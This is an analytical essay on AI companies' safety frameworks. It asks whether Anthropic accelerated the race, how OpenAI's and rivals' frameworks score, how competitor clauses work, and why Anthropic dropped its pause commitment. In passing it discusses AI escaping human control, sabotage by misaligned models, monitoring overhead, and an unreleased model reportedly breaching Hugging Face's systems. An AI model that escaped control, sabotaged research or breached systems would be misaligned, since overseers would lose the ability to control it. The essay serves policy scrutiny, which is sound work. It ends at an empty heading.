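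If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its rivals would probably match its best models within months. But Anthropic may have sped up the race by more than that, since OpenAI and Google may be moving as fast as they are partly because Claude is close behind or ahead. The small gap between the companies' models doesn't rule this out, because it comes from a world in which Anthropic competes. Similarly, when runners finish seconds apart, their times alone don't show whether one of them set a pace that made everyone faster, or whether any of them could have dropped out without much changing the winning time.

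Amodei's own statements make it hard to treat Anthropic's effect on the speed of the race as negligible. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and he calls his company's six-week delay "very substantial". By that standard, if competition from Anthropic sped up the field by six weeks, that would also be substantial.

Jaan Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic's first funding round, makes a narrower version of the reply about his own money. He accepts that it is fair to ask why someone worried about AI would invest in it. But he points out that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and thinks that ordinary venture capitalists would have backed Anthropic if he had not. He spends the proceeds of such investments on AI safety. The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest, mainly to avoid signalling approval of plans that he thought would increase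 the risk. Tallinn may well be right that his own money made little difference, but this defends him better than it defends Anthropic, which would still have joined the race if others had funded it.

Other defenders think critics care too much about speed. They argue that if everyone who worries about AI risk refuses to work at the frontier, the main effect is to leave that work to people who don't worry, and any slowdown is secondary. This is a serious argument for having careful people at the labs. How far it supports Anthropic depends on whether those people changed more by founding a company than they could have at OpenAI or elsewhere.

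### Which practices did rivals copy?

Anthropic's influence on its rivals is supposed to make up for the speed it adds to the race. Evidence that a rival took a practice from Anthropic should show that Anthropic had it first, that the rival's version closely resembles Anthropic's, and that the rival had no other obvious reason to adopt it.

| Practice | What rivals did | Other possible causes | Link to Anthropic |
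|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Published similar ones three and eight months after Anthropic | White House commitments of July 2023, and the Seoul summit of May 2024 | Plausible |
| Safety frameworks at Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI | Published final or draft versions around the Paris summit | They had promised governments to do so by then | Indirect at best |
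| Embedded evaluators | OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic | Public and political pressure | Strong for the promise |
| Practices that recruits praised | Became "much more interested", according to Amodei | Unknown | Impossible to check |

The timing of the safety frameworks and their shared if-then design help Anthropic's case. But Google DeepMind published its framework only days before the Seoul summit, so government pressure could explain the timing, even if Anthropic's example influenced the content.

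Embedded evaluators are the clearest case, because a named rival publicly took up Anthropic's specific proposal soon after Anthropic made it. Amodei also says the White House Accord advocated similar steps across the industry. However, promising to admit evaluators is less valuable than actually having them at work.

Amodei's evidence from recruitment could be the most important of all if it holds up, because competition for staff would put constant pressure on rival companies without the need for a summit. However, he doesn't name the practices or the companies. If he listed both, with dates, outsiders could compare his account with what the rivals did next.

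Anthropic's influence can also lower standards. Calvin says that Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy. Rivals that copy Anthropic's precautions may copy its exceptions too. Anyone who credits Anthropic's example for rivals' safety frameworks should also expect rivals to follow its lead on automated research.

### Lost time against influence

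Whether Anthropic lowers the overall risk, as Amodei claims, depends on three quantities: the number of months by which Anthropic has brought dangerous AI forward, the risk that each lost month adds, and the risk that Anthropic removes through its influence and its safety research. The net change in risk is

(months lost × risk added per month) − risk removed.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe would have been 20% without Anthropic, and that Anthropic's influence and research lower it by 2 percentage points. The chance with Anthropic would then be as follows.

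| Time lost because of Anthropic | Each month adds 0.1 points | Each month adds 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 18.2% | 19% |
| 12 months | 19.2% | 24% |

With these invented numbers, Anthropic does good in three cases and harm in one. It breaks even at four lost months if each adds half a point of risk, and at twenty if each adds a tenth of a point. But if its influence and research remove only half a point of risk instead of two, the break-even points fall to one month and five months, and Anthropic does good only in the top left case.

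Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about these quantities. Some of the harshest critics think nobody can ever control AI well enough to be safe, so they give Anthropic's safety research little or no weight. On that assumption, almost any lost time is enough to condemn the company. An employee who has worked at Anthropic since 2021 replied that it has published important safety and interpretability research, and that he would have left and spoken out if he had thought the critics were right. He has seen much that outsiders haven't, though he also has reasons to think well of his employer.

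Extra time lowers the risk if researchers use it to improve safeguards or governments use it to pass laws, but it does little if everybody waits. Amodei's call for pacing implies that he now puts a high value on time. If time is that valuable, any months already lost because of Anthropic matter more, unless time early in the race was worth much less than time near the end.

Nobody has measured how many months were lost to a faster race, though researchers can argue about the value of a month and examine particular safety methods and copied practices. Release dates don't show when rival models would have appeared if Anthropic had never existed. The best evidence would be rivals' own records of why they moved up a launch or raised a training budget after a new version of Claude came out, but those companies have little reason to publish them.

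## How much do the companies' written safety frameworks commit them to?

Anthropic counts its rivals' adoption of safety frameworks as a success of its own example. How much that success matters depends on what the frameworks require companies to do and how easily companies can release themselves from those requirements.

### One framework up close

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is firm in some parts and loose in others. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented route to such harm. In biology, a model is High if it helps a novice with basic technical training make a known threat, and Critical if it helps an expert develop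 a highly dangerous new one.

OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard, so it could end a halt by setting the standard itself and then judging that it had met it. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

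On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold, in cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, the company had said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that dates largely from 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

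OpenAI had good reasons to add what it had left out. But a company that sets its standard as a model reaches the threshold does so when it has the most to lose from a strict one. Outsiders could learn from the 2025 text that OpenAI would stop at Critical, but not what it would need to do before starting again. In November, OpenAI described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*, from isolated test environments during research to monitoring after release. That description is useful, but OpenAI can change its practice without breaking a promise.

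### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies. Their 65 criteria adapt practices from older high-risk industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Four equally weighted groups of criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and decides what is acceptable, what safeguards it uses against them, and who governs the process.

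Each company received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the practice, 25% means it covers the practice partially, with sparse details, and 50% means it covers the practice moderately, with important gaps. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may consider". One researcher initially scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

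| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
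| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

Anthropic's score of 34% means that its text, on average, falls between partial and moderate coverage of what an older industry would put in writing. It doesn't measure how safe the company's models are. The score is for version 2.2 of the RSP, from May 2025, which predates RSP 3.0. The bottom row describes a hypothetical company that copies the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median.

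### Where the frameworks are weakest

All twelve companies did badly on risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state it as a probability and a severity, and none does. OpenAI comes closer than most by defining severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But it doesn't say how likely such a harm may be before the company must act. A company that would accept a 1% chance of killing thousands of people could publish the same definition as one that would accept a one-in-a-million chance. Without the probability, outsiders can't check whether a company has set its thresholds appropriately.

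Almost no company promises to look for risks beyond those its framework already lists. Nine companies scored 0% for this, and the rest scored no more than 10%. Most monitor two to four kinds of risk, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI once promised more. In the first version of its framework, it included a "dedicated workstream" for finding new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete.

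The frameworks also rarely commit companies to independent oversight. Seven companies scored 0% for internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also 0%, and only Anthropic, which has a Responsible Scaling Officer, described such a post in any detail. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored well on board oversight. But no company promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

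The companies' promises to stop development are also weak. None scored above 50% for a policy of halting when the required safeguards are not ready. Four scored 50%, including xAI, which said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

The companies did much better at describing how they decide whether to release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. A reader can therefore learn from most frameworks who will make the decision, but not what evidence would lead them to decide against a release.

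Stelling and colleagues suggest different reasons for the low scores in the last two rows of the table. In governance, the best practices combined reach 75%, but the median is only 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and auditors for decades, so the practices exist, but most AI companies have not adopted them. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined reach only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to calculate the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe.

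The best score on 16 of the 65 criteria came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues place at the frontier. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for both its risk committee and its promise of yearly external audits. A company with weaker models can make strict promises more easily, because it may never have to keep them. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so the assessment that ranked G42 third was not quite neutral.

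The researchers acknowledge other limits. They scored only the frameworks, so a company could score well for detailed promises that it breaks, or badly because it hasn't written down its good practices. They checked whether a framework describes a process without judging how good the process is, so a company could earn points for a clear threshold that it had set far too high. They also relied on judgement to set the scores and weights, although they published their reasons for all 780 scores.

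SaferAI scored only the companies' written frameworks, which changed the ranking. Meta finished slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because its framework described threat scenarios and monitoring more explicitly. AI Lab Watch, a project that also counted what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The SaferAI scores are therefore a good guide to what companies have promised, but not to which company is safest.

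### What seven outside graders concluded

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers conduct as well as promises. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Five are academics who work on AI: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng. The others are Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode.

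Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C on the scorecard, although the report's text gives OpenAI a C+ for the same score of 2.28. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The other four companies had not published a framework.

The panel's B− and SaferAI's 34% measure different things, though the B− may look generous by comparison, particularly since the panel graded Anthropic after it had published RSP 3.0. SaferAI added up the contents of each document, while each grader on the panel was free to decide which features mattered most. The two results are also not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for this part of the index.

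A few indicators reflect the institute's own interests as a campaigning group. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, though neither indicator is in the frameworks section. A more serious limitation is that the institute had to assume companies' official reports were true. It also stopped collecting evidence before an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and before OpenAI classed Astra as Critical.

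The panel's most damaging finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own when they approached a danger line. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had created a durable alternative.

The index's summary attributes to "reviewers" the view that these retreats "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In the detailed findings, one reviewer makes this judgement, and it is about Anthropic. The evidence that all four companies retreated is stronger than the evidence that Anthropic caused the others to do so. OpenAI, for example, loosened its framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic published RSP 3.0.

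Stelling and colleagues found that two companies loosened their frameworks during the study. xAI wrote in February 2025 that it "would" take certain steps, but in August it changed this to "may" and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind removed an example from its threshold for automated AI research, which had mentioned a doubling of the rate of progress between 2020 and 2024. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Each change makes it harder for outsiders to show that the company has broken a commitment.

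### Clauses that depend on competitors

A competitor clause lets a company relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without equivalent ones. OpenAI's is the most explicit. The company wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements".

A rumour about a rival's model in training therefore wouldn't trigger the clause, which requires a release. OpenAI also requires itself to rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously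 ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

Google DeepMind's provision does not require a triggering event. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 3.0 of its framework formally allows the company to use "marginal risk increases relative to competitors to justify deployment decisions". Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what other companies' models already create. Version 2.0 had no such provision. The company also measures its capability thresholds against models already "widely available".

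Meta built a comparison with rival models into its risk threshold. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, a model crossed the threshold only if it "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's model would not meet that test, and the stricter rules would not apply. Meta has since published a more detailed framework, though the Future of Life Institute found that the company had also weakened its commitment to pausing. Anthropic's RSP 2.2 also contained a clause about competitors.

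OpenAI's biology threshold avoids this problem because it compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. If a rival releases a dangerous model in 2026, OpenAI's own model still counts as High, and the company must openly invoke its clause to do less. Meta's wording allowed every new model from a competitor to raise the bar for calling Meta's model dangerous, without Meta having to relax any rule.

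There is a reasonable argument for competitor clauses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors are less strict. A clause can also discourage haste in an assurance game, where each company prefers to be careful as long as its rivals are, because a promise to match a rival gives that rival a reason to stay careful. This works only if the rival knows what will trigger the response and can see the response when it comes. OpenAI's clause meets these conditions fairly well, since it names a trigger and requires a public statement, but Meta's "uniquely enable" wording does not.

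### When does one more unsafe model matter?

Competitor clauses rely on the idea that a company adds little to a danger that others have already created. Whether that is true depends on the kind of danger. The table shows the chance that something goes wrong in three invented cases, all of which assume that models fail independently of one another. In the first two, a criminal tries every model on the market.

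| Danger | One model | Two models | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, when at least one model has no safeguards | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misuse, when each model's safeguards fail against 10% of criminals | 10% | 19% | 41% |
| Escape from human control, with a 1% chance for each model | 1% | 2% | 4.9% |

The marginal-risk argument holds in the first row. A criminal needs only one model that will help, so a second unsafe model adds almost no risk. It might add more if it were cheaper or more capable, or if the first company later fixed or withdrew its model.

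The argument already fails in the second row, because every extra model gives the criminal another chance. This matters because OpenAI's clause applies when a rival lacks comparable safeguards, even if the rival has some. Suppose that a rival's safeguards fail against half of all criminals and OpenAI's fail against 10%. A criminal who tries both models succeeds 55% of the time. If OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards until they fail 40% of the time, they are still more protective than the rival's, but the criminal succeeds 70% of the time. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would rule this out if the company applied it strictly. That condition therefore limits OpenAI more than the promise to remain "more protective" does, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition.

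The argument is weakest in the third row. The harm from a model that escapes human control doesn't depend on a criminal choosing that model, and a careless rival doesn't make the escape any less likely. If five companies each carry an independent 1% risk, the total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. The fifth company adds 0.96 percentage points, almost as much as the first, even though each company can truthfully say that most of the danger comes from the others.

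The total risk grows further when companies match a riskier rival. If one company's risk rises to 3% while the other four stay at 1%, the total is 6.8%. If the four then relax to the rival's level, the total becomes 14.1%, even though none of them exceeds the rival's risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that one company's lower standards also lower the baseline for the rest.

These totals assume that the models fail independently. AI companies use similar training methods, so a shared flaw might make all five models escape together or not at all. In that extreme case, the total risk would be 1%, and the fifth company would add no risk. The real total is probably somewhere in between. But a company that uses this argument to play down the risk it adds should have to show that its model shares its rivals' flaws and has none of its own.

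Frameworks could allow competitor clauses for some kinds of misuse but exclude them for loss of control. OpenAI's post doesn't make this distinction. It uses the general term "high-risk system", and self-improvement is one of the risks OpenAI tracks under its framework.

In a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with its index, Russell said companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". OpenAI's text doesn't go quite that far, because it rules out a meaningful increase in overall risk. But this limits only the marginal risk. If rivals have already made the situation dangerous, a model may add little to the overall risk and still be unsafe, and the clauses leave room for releasing it.

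### Publish early or meet a mature standard?

Holden Karnofsky, a long-standing advocate of if-then commitments who joined Anthropic in 2025, defends publishing imperfect policies early and improving them with experience. On this view, a company that had waited in 2023 until it could calculate the probability of a catastrophe would still have no framework. An early policy makes staff try out tests and safeguards while mistakes do little harm. If critics treat every revision as a betrayal, companies will protect themselves by promising less.

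OpenAI's framework contains some evidence for this defence. In its footnotes, OpenAI writes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's updated RSP, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. A rival's written statement is better evidence of influence than publication dates. It also suggests that companies can improve on each other's published drafts.

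Critics prefer to start from the standards of mature industries. Stelling and colleagues argue that AI companies may not be able to learn gradually from accidents, as those industries did. An engineered pandemic or an uncontrollable AI system could do irreversible harm the first time, and capabilities may grow faster than safeguards. On this view, companies should write down their safeguards and limits before they need them.

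One difficulty with this argument is that frontier AI lacks the long record of failures that helps older industries estimate risks. If a company announced that it accepted a one in a million chance of catastrophe per model, nobody could check the figure, and it might give the public false confidence. Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

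The early-release defence can excuse a missing probability, because the science isn't ready, but not a missing internal auditor or a company's failure to promise that outside evaluators may publish what they find. A company could fix both of those within months, without any new discovery about AI.

Defenders also predict that the policies will improve. The record is mixed, because the frameworks now cover more dangers but bind the companies less firmly if one arises. Google DeepMind has added manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models to its framework. OpenAI now tracks self-improvement as a separate risk, with a partly numerical threshold. One sign that a model has reached the Critical level is that a generational improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Over the same period, four leading companies weakened their promises to stop.

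Some of these retreats may reflect what companies have learned, since an early threshold can turn out to be in the wrong place, but outsiders can't tell unless the company explains the change. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a log of every change with the reasons for it. Critics could then at least dispute those reasons. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, but they credit Anthropic with explaining at length why it removed its pause commitment in RSP 3.0.

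## Did Anthropic break its promise to pause?

Anthropic removed the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026. Critics called this a broken promise. Defenders answered that the company had always expected to revise the policy, and that nobody should have read it as a promise to stop while others carried on. Anthropic has published nine versions of the RSP, so readers can check much of this against the text.

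### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow the required safety procedures. It used "scaling" to mean making models more capable, whether through more computing power or better training methods.

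To determine when a pause was needed, Anthropic said it would test a model for dangerous capabilities each time the model's effective compute (computing power, adjusted for improvements in training methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning when the model had about a sixth of the effective compute that would make it dangerous. Because this margin was larger than the fourfold growth allowed between tests, a model that reached the warning level just after one test would still be below the danger level at the next.

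If a model set off a warning before the next level of safeguards was ready, Anthropic would stop training it and investigate. If the test turned out to be too cautious, the company could write a new one, update the policy and resume training. Otherwise, training would wait until the safeguards were ready. If the model had already passed the danger level, Anthropic would lock down its weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could support a pause.

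Anthropic allowed itself one exception, for an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state whose reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI would help defend against. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would publish its reasons as far as possible. A commercial rival with weaker safeguards doesn't fit that description.

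In 2023, Anthropic explicitly rejected the marginal-risk argument that it later adopted. It wrote in a footnote that it would judge a model's danger by comparing the model with what people could do without advanced AI. It would leave other companies' language models out of the comparison to avoid a "race to the bottom". If those models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

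### A wider exception

Anthropic broadened the emergency exception into a competitor clause in the second version of the policy, as Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed "a serious risk for the world". The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. In return, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including the danger from its own models, and work hard to persuade the US government to regulate.

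The exception no longer required the other developer to be anything like a rogue state, or catastrophe to be imminent. Anthropic also dropped the promise to consult governments before acting. It put the clause in a footnote to a paragraph about how the board approves changes to the policy, an odd place for an exception to the main promise. Anthropic still told the public on the opening pages that, without adequate safeguards, it would not train or release models that could cause a catastrophe.

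The second version softened the pause too. If ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could first use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or storing the weights on an isolated network. If those weren't enough, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. Anthropic would still pause the training of any equally capable model until ASL-3 security was in place, but training could continue before the safeguards against misuse were ready.

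Anthropic dropped another promise in version 2.1 of its policy, in March 2025. It had originally promised to define the tests for ASL-4, the next safety level up, before it trained models that needed ASL-3. It decided that capabilities don't come neatly grouped in levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Two months later it activated ASL-3. By then it had added a higher threshold for biological and similar weapons, but had left most of the matching safeguards undefined.

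### The change before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published version 2.2 on 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected with ASL-3 safeguards. The new version narrowed the ASL-3 security standard's coverage of insiders who might steal the weights. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

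Anthropic used "sophisticated" in an unusual way, applying it to any insider who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or who can ask for temporary access. An engineer with routine access therefore counts as sophisticated, even if he has no skill at theft. This definition excluded the employees best placed to steal a model.

Anthropic gave reasons in its changelog. It argued that the danger from biological weapons at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets a model to ignore its safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft, which few employees were capable of. Anthropic worried mainly that models able to automate research would sabotage its work from the inside, which better protection of the weights would not prevent. These points are reasonable, but an employee who stole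 the weights could also publish them. Everyone would then have an unguarded copy, and Anthropic couldn't fix that the way it can fix a jailbreak.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, criticised the change. Anthropic called it "a minor revision" and openly recorded the new wording. The timing is harder to defend. Anthropic narrowed the requirement days before it had to comply, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have met the original one.

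### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

All of these amendments still required Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level. Anthropic dropped that requirement in version 3.0. It divided the policy into its own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of what its rivals do, and recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. The table compares version 2.2 with version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest version.

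| Danger | Required in version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan now | Recommended for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices making known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Expert teams making more advanced weapons | Probably ASL-4 safeguards, not yet defined | Protection as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Much stronger safeguards, probably including security at about RAND level 4 |
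| AI that automates AI research | ASL-3 security and a written safety case, then at least ASL-4 security | Research on security, logs of AI development, alignment tests and Risk Reports | Security at about RAND level 4, and protection against malicious insiders, including the chief executive |
| Sabotage by misaligned AI | No separate threshold | An account of the risk and the monitoring in Risk Reports | A strong argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage with lasting catastrophic effects |

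RAND, an American research institute, grades the security of model weights on a scale from 1 to 5. Level 4 is meant to stop theft by state-level attackers. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected to need this kind of protection for its own most dangerous future models, but now it only recommends it.

Anthropic also gave up its separate threshold for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, just as it was finding it hard to show that its models were below that threshold. Under the old policy, if a model reached the threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from misaligned AI to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that a model had crossed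 it. Crossing it would not necessarily have forced a pause, since ASL-3 security was already in place and Anthropic had chosen to publish a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

Other changes attracted less attention. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of dangers, along with its references to cyber operations, without explaining why. It had never set a formal threshold for cyberattacks, only promised to keep assessing the risk. But six months later, OpenAI's Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Anthropic also changed what it meant by catastrophe. Its examples in 2023 were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while those in the current version are "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

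Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the anonymous channel for reporting violations, and a yearly outside review of whether it follows its own procedures.

The most important addition is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report must describe the danger from Anthropic's models, including some that the company uses only internally, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals have already created the danger, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The Trust, which is separate from the shareholders, can elect a majority of the board.

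Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. By 2 April, five weeks after publishing the first roadmap, it had met two goals by launching some research projects on unusually strong security and finishing an internal report on how keeping data for longer or shorter periods could improve its safeguards. These were fairly easy goals, though Anthropic did replace the security goal with more detailed ones. A better test will be whether it can develop, as planned, an in-house method of attacking its own safeguards that finds more flaws than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme.

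### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Version 3 does contain some promises to delay "highly capable" models. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' safety, delaying if necessary, when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument.

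The promises don't cover a close race in which even one serious rival is careless or secretive. This may well be the usual situation, since Amodei estimates that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The promises also don't cover biological weapons, because Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" only if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. In other cases, the company says it "would strongly consider" a pause, which doesn't commit it to one.

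Williams and Freund point out that the new version reverses Anthropic's starting point. Under the second version, Anthropic started with a high level of required safeguards and could lower it if a rival was reckless. Now it starts with a lower level and raises it if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The difference is greatest when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which by its own account will often be the case. Before, it would have had to keep its stricter safeguards until it had reason to think a rival was dangerous, but now it doesn't have to adopt them until it has evidence that its rivals are safe or far behind.

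### The revisions since February

Anthropic made four more revisions between April and July 2026, and version 3.4 was still the latest in mid-November. Most of the changes were modest. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic can pause whenever it sees fit, and version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.4 narrowed the group of employees entitled to read the full reports, which had included all staff with ordinary clearance, to at least 200 people.

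The changes to the threshold for automated research are more important, because the promises to delay depend on that threshold. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if it doubles the overall rate of AI progress. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means two years' growth in one, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

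In July, Anthropic added that a model doesn't meet the second test if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Suppose human researchers alone could now manage only threefold growth a year, because the easy improvements have run out, but help from AI keeps growth at ninefold. AI would then have doubled the speed of progress, fitting two years of threefold growth into one, but the test would not be met. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend gives little reason to expect runaway progress. That may be right, but the company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research before the promises to delay apply.

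### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan defend the change by pointing to the collective action problem, in which a company that pauses alone may leave the least careful developers in the lead. Anthropic adds that a company that fell behind could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Karnofsky has a conflict of interest, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, but he has explained the reasoning in more detail than anyone else.

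He thinks the old policy was also distorting Anthropic's judgement. Staff generally understood ASL-4 to require protecting models from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without halting development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. RAND describes its security level 5 as "currently not possible". Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have meant halting or drastically slowing development, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. Anthropic admits that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but says this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

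The admission is candid, and it makes the old policy look weaker than its supporters believed. But it doesn't show that removing the pause was the only remedy. The temptation existed because Anthropic itself decided whether its models had crossed a threshold. Giving that decision to independent assessors would also have reduced the temptation, and would have kept the promise in place.

Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would work as a warning. He expects it would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its rivals, some of whom would see an opportunity. He argues that the leader of a race is in a better position to propose a truce than someone who has dropped out. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but doesn't think anyone can specify them reliably in advance.

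Karnofsky's best evidence about how promises work comes from ASL-3. To keep people from using Claude to make biological weapons, teams across the company had to build classifiers, run them in every product, deal with customers the classifiers wrongly blocked, and persuade business partners to use them. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something very like the RSP. He concludes that goals are most useful when they are ambitious but achievable, and he thinks the Roadmap's goals are both. But the example also supports the critics, because ASL-3 was a condition for releasing a model and the Roadmap's goals are not.

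### What people were told

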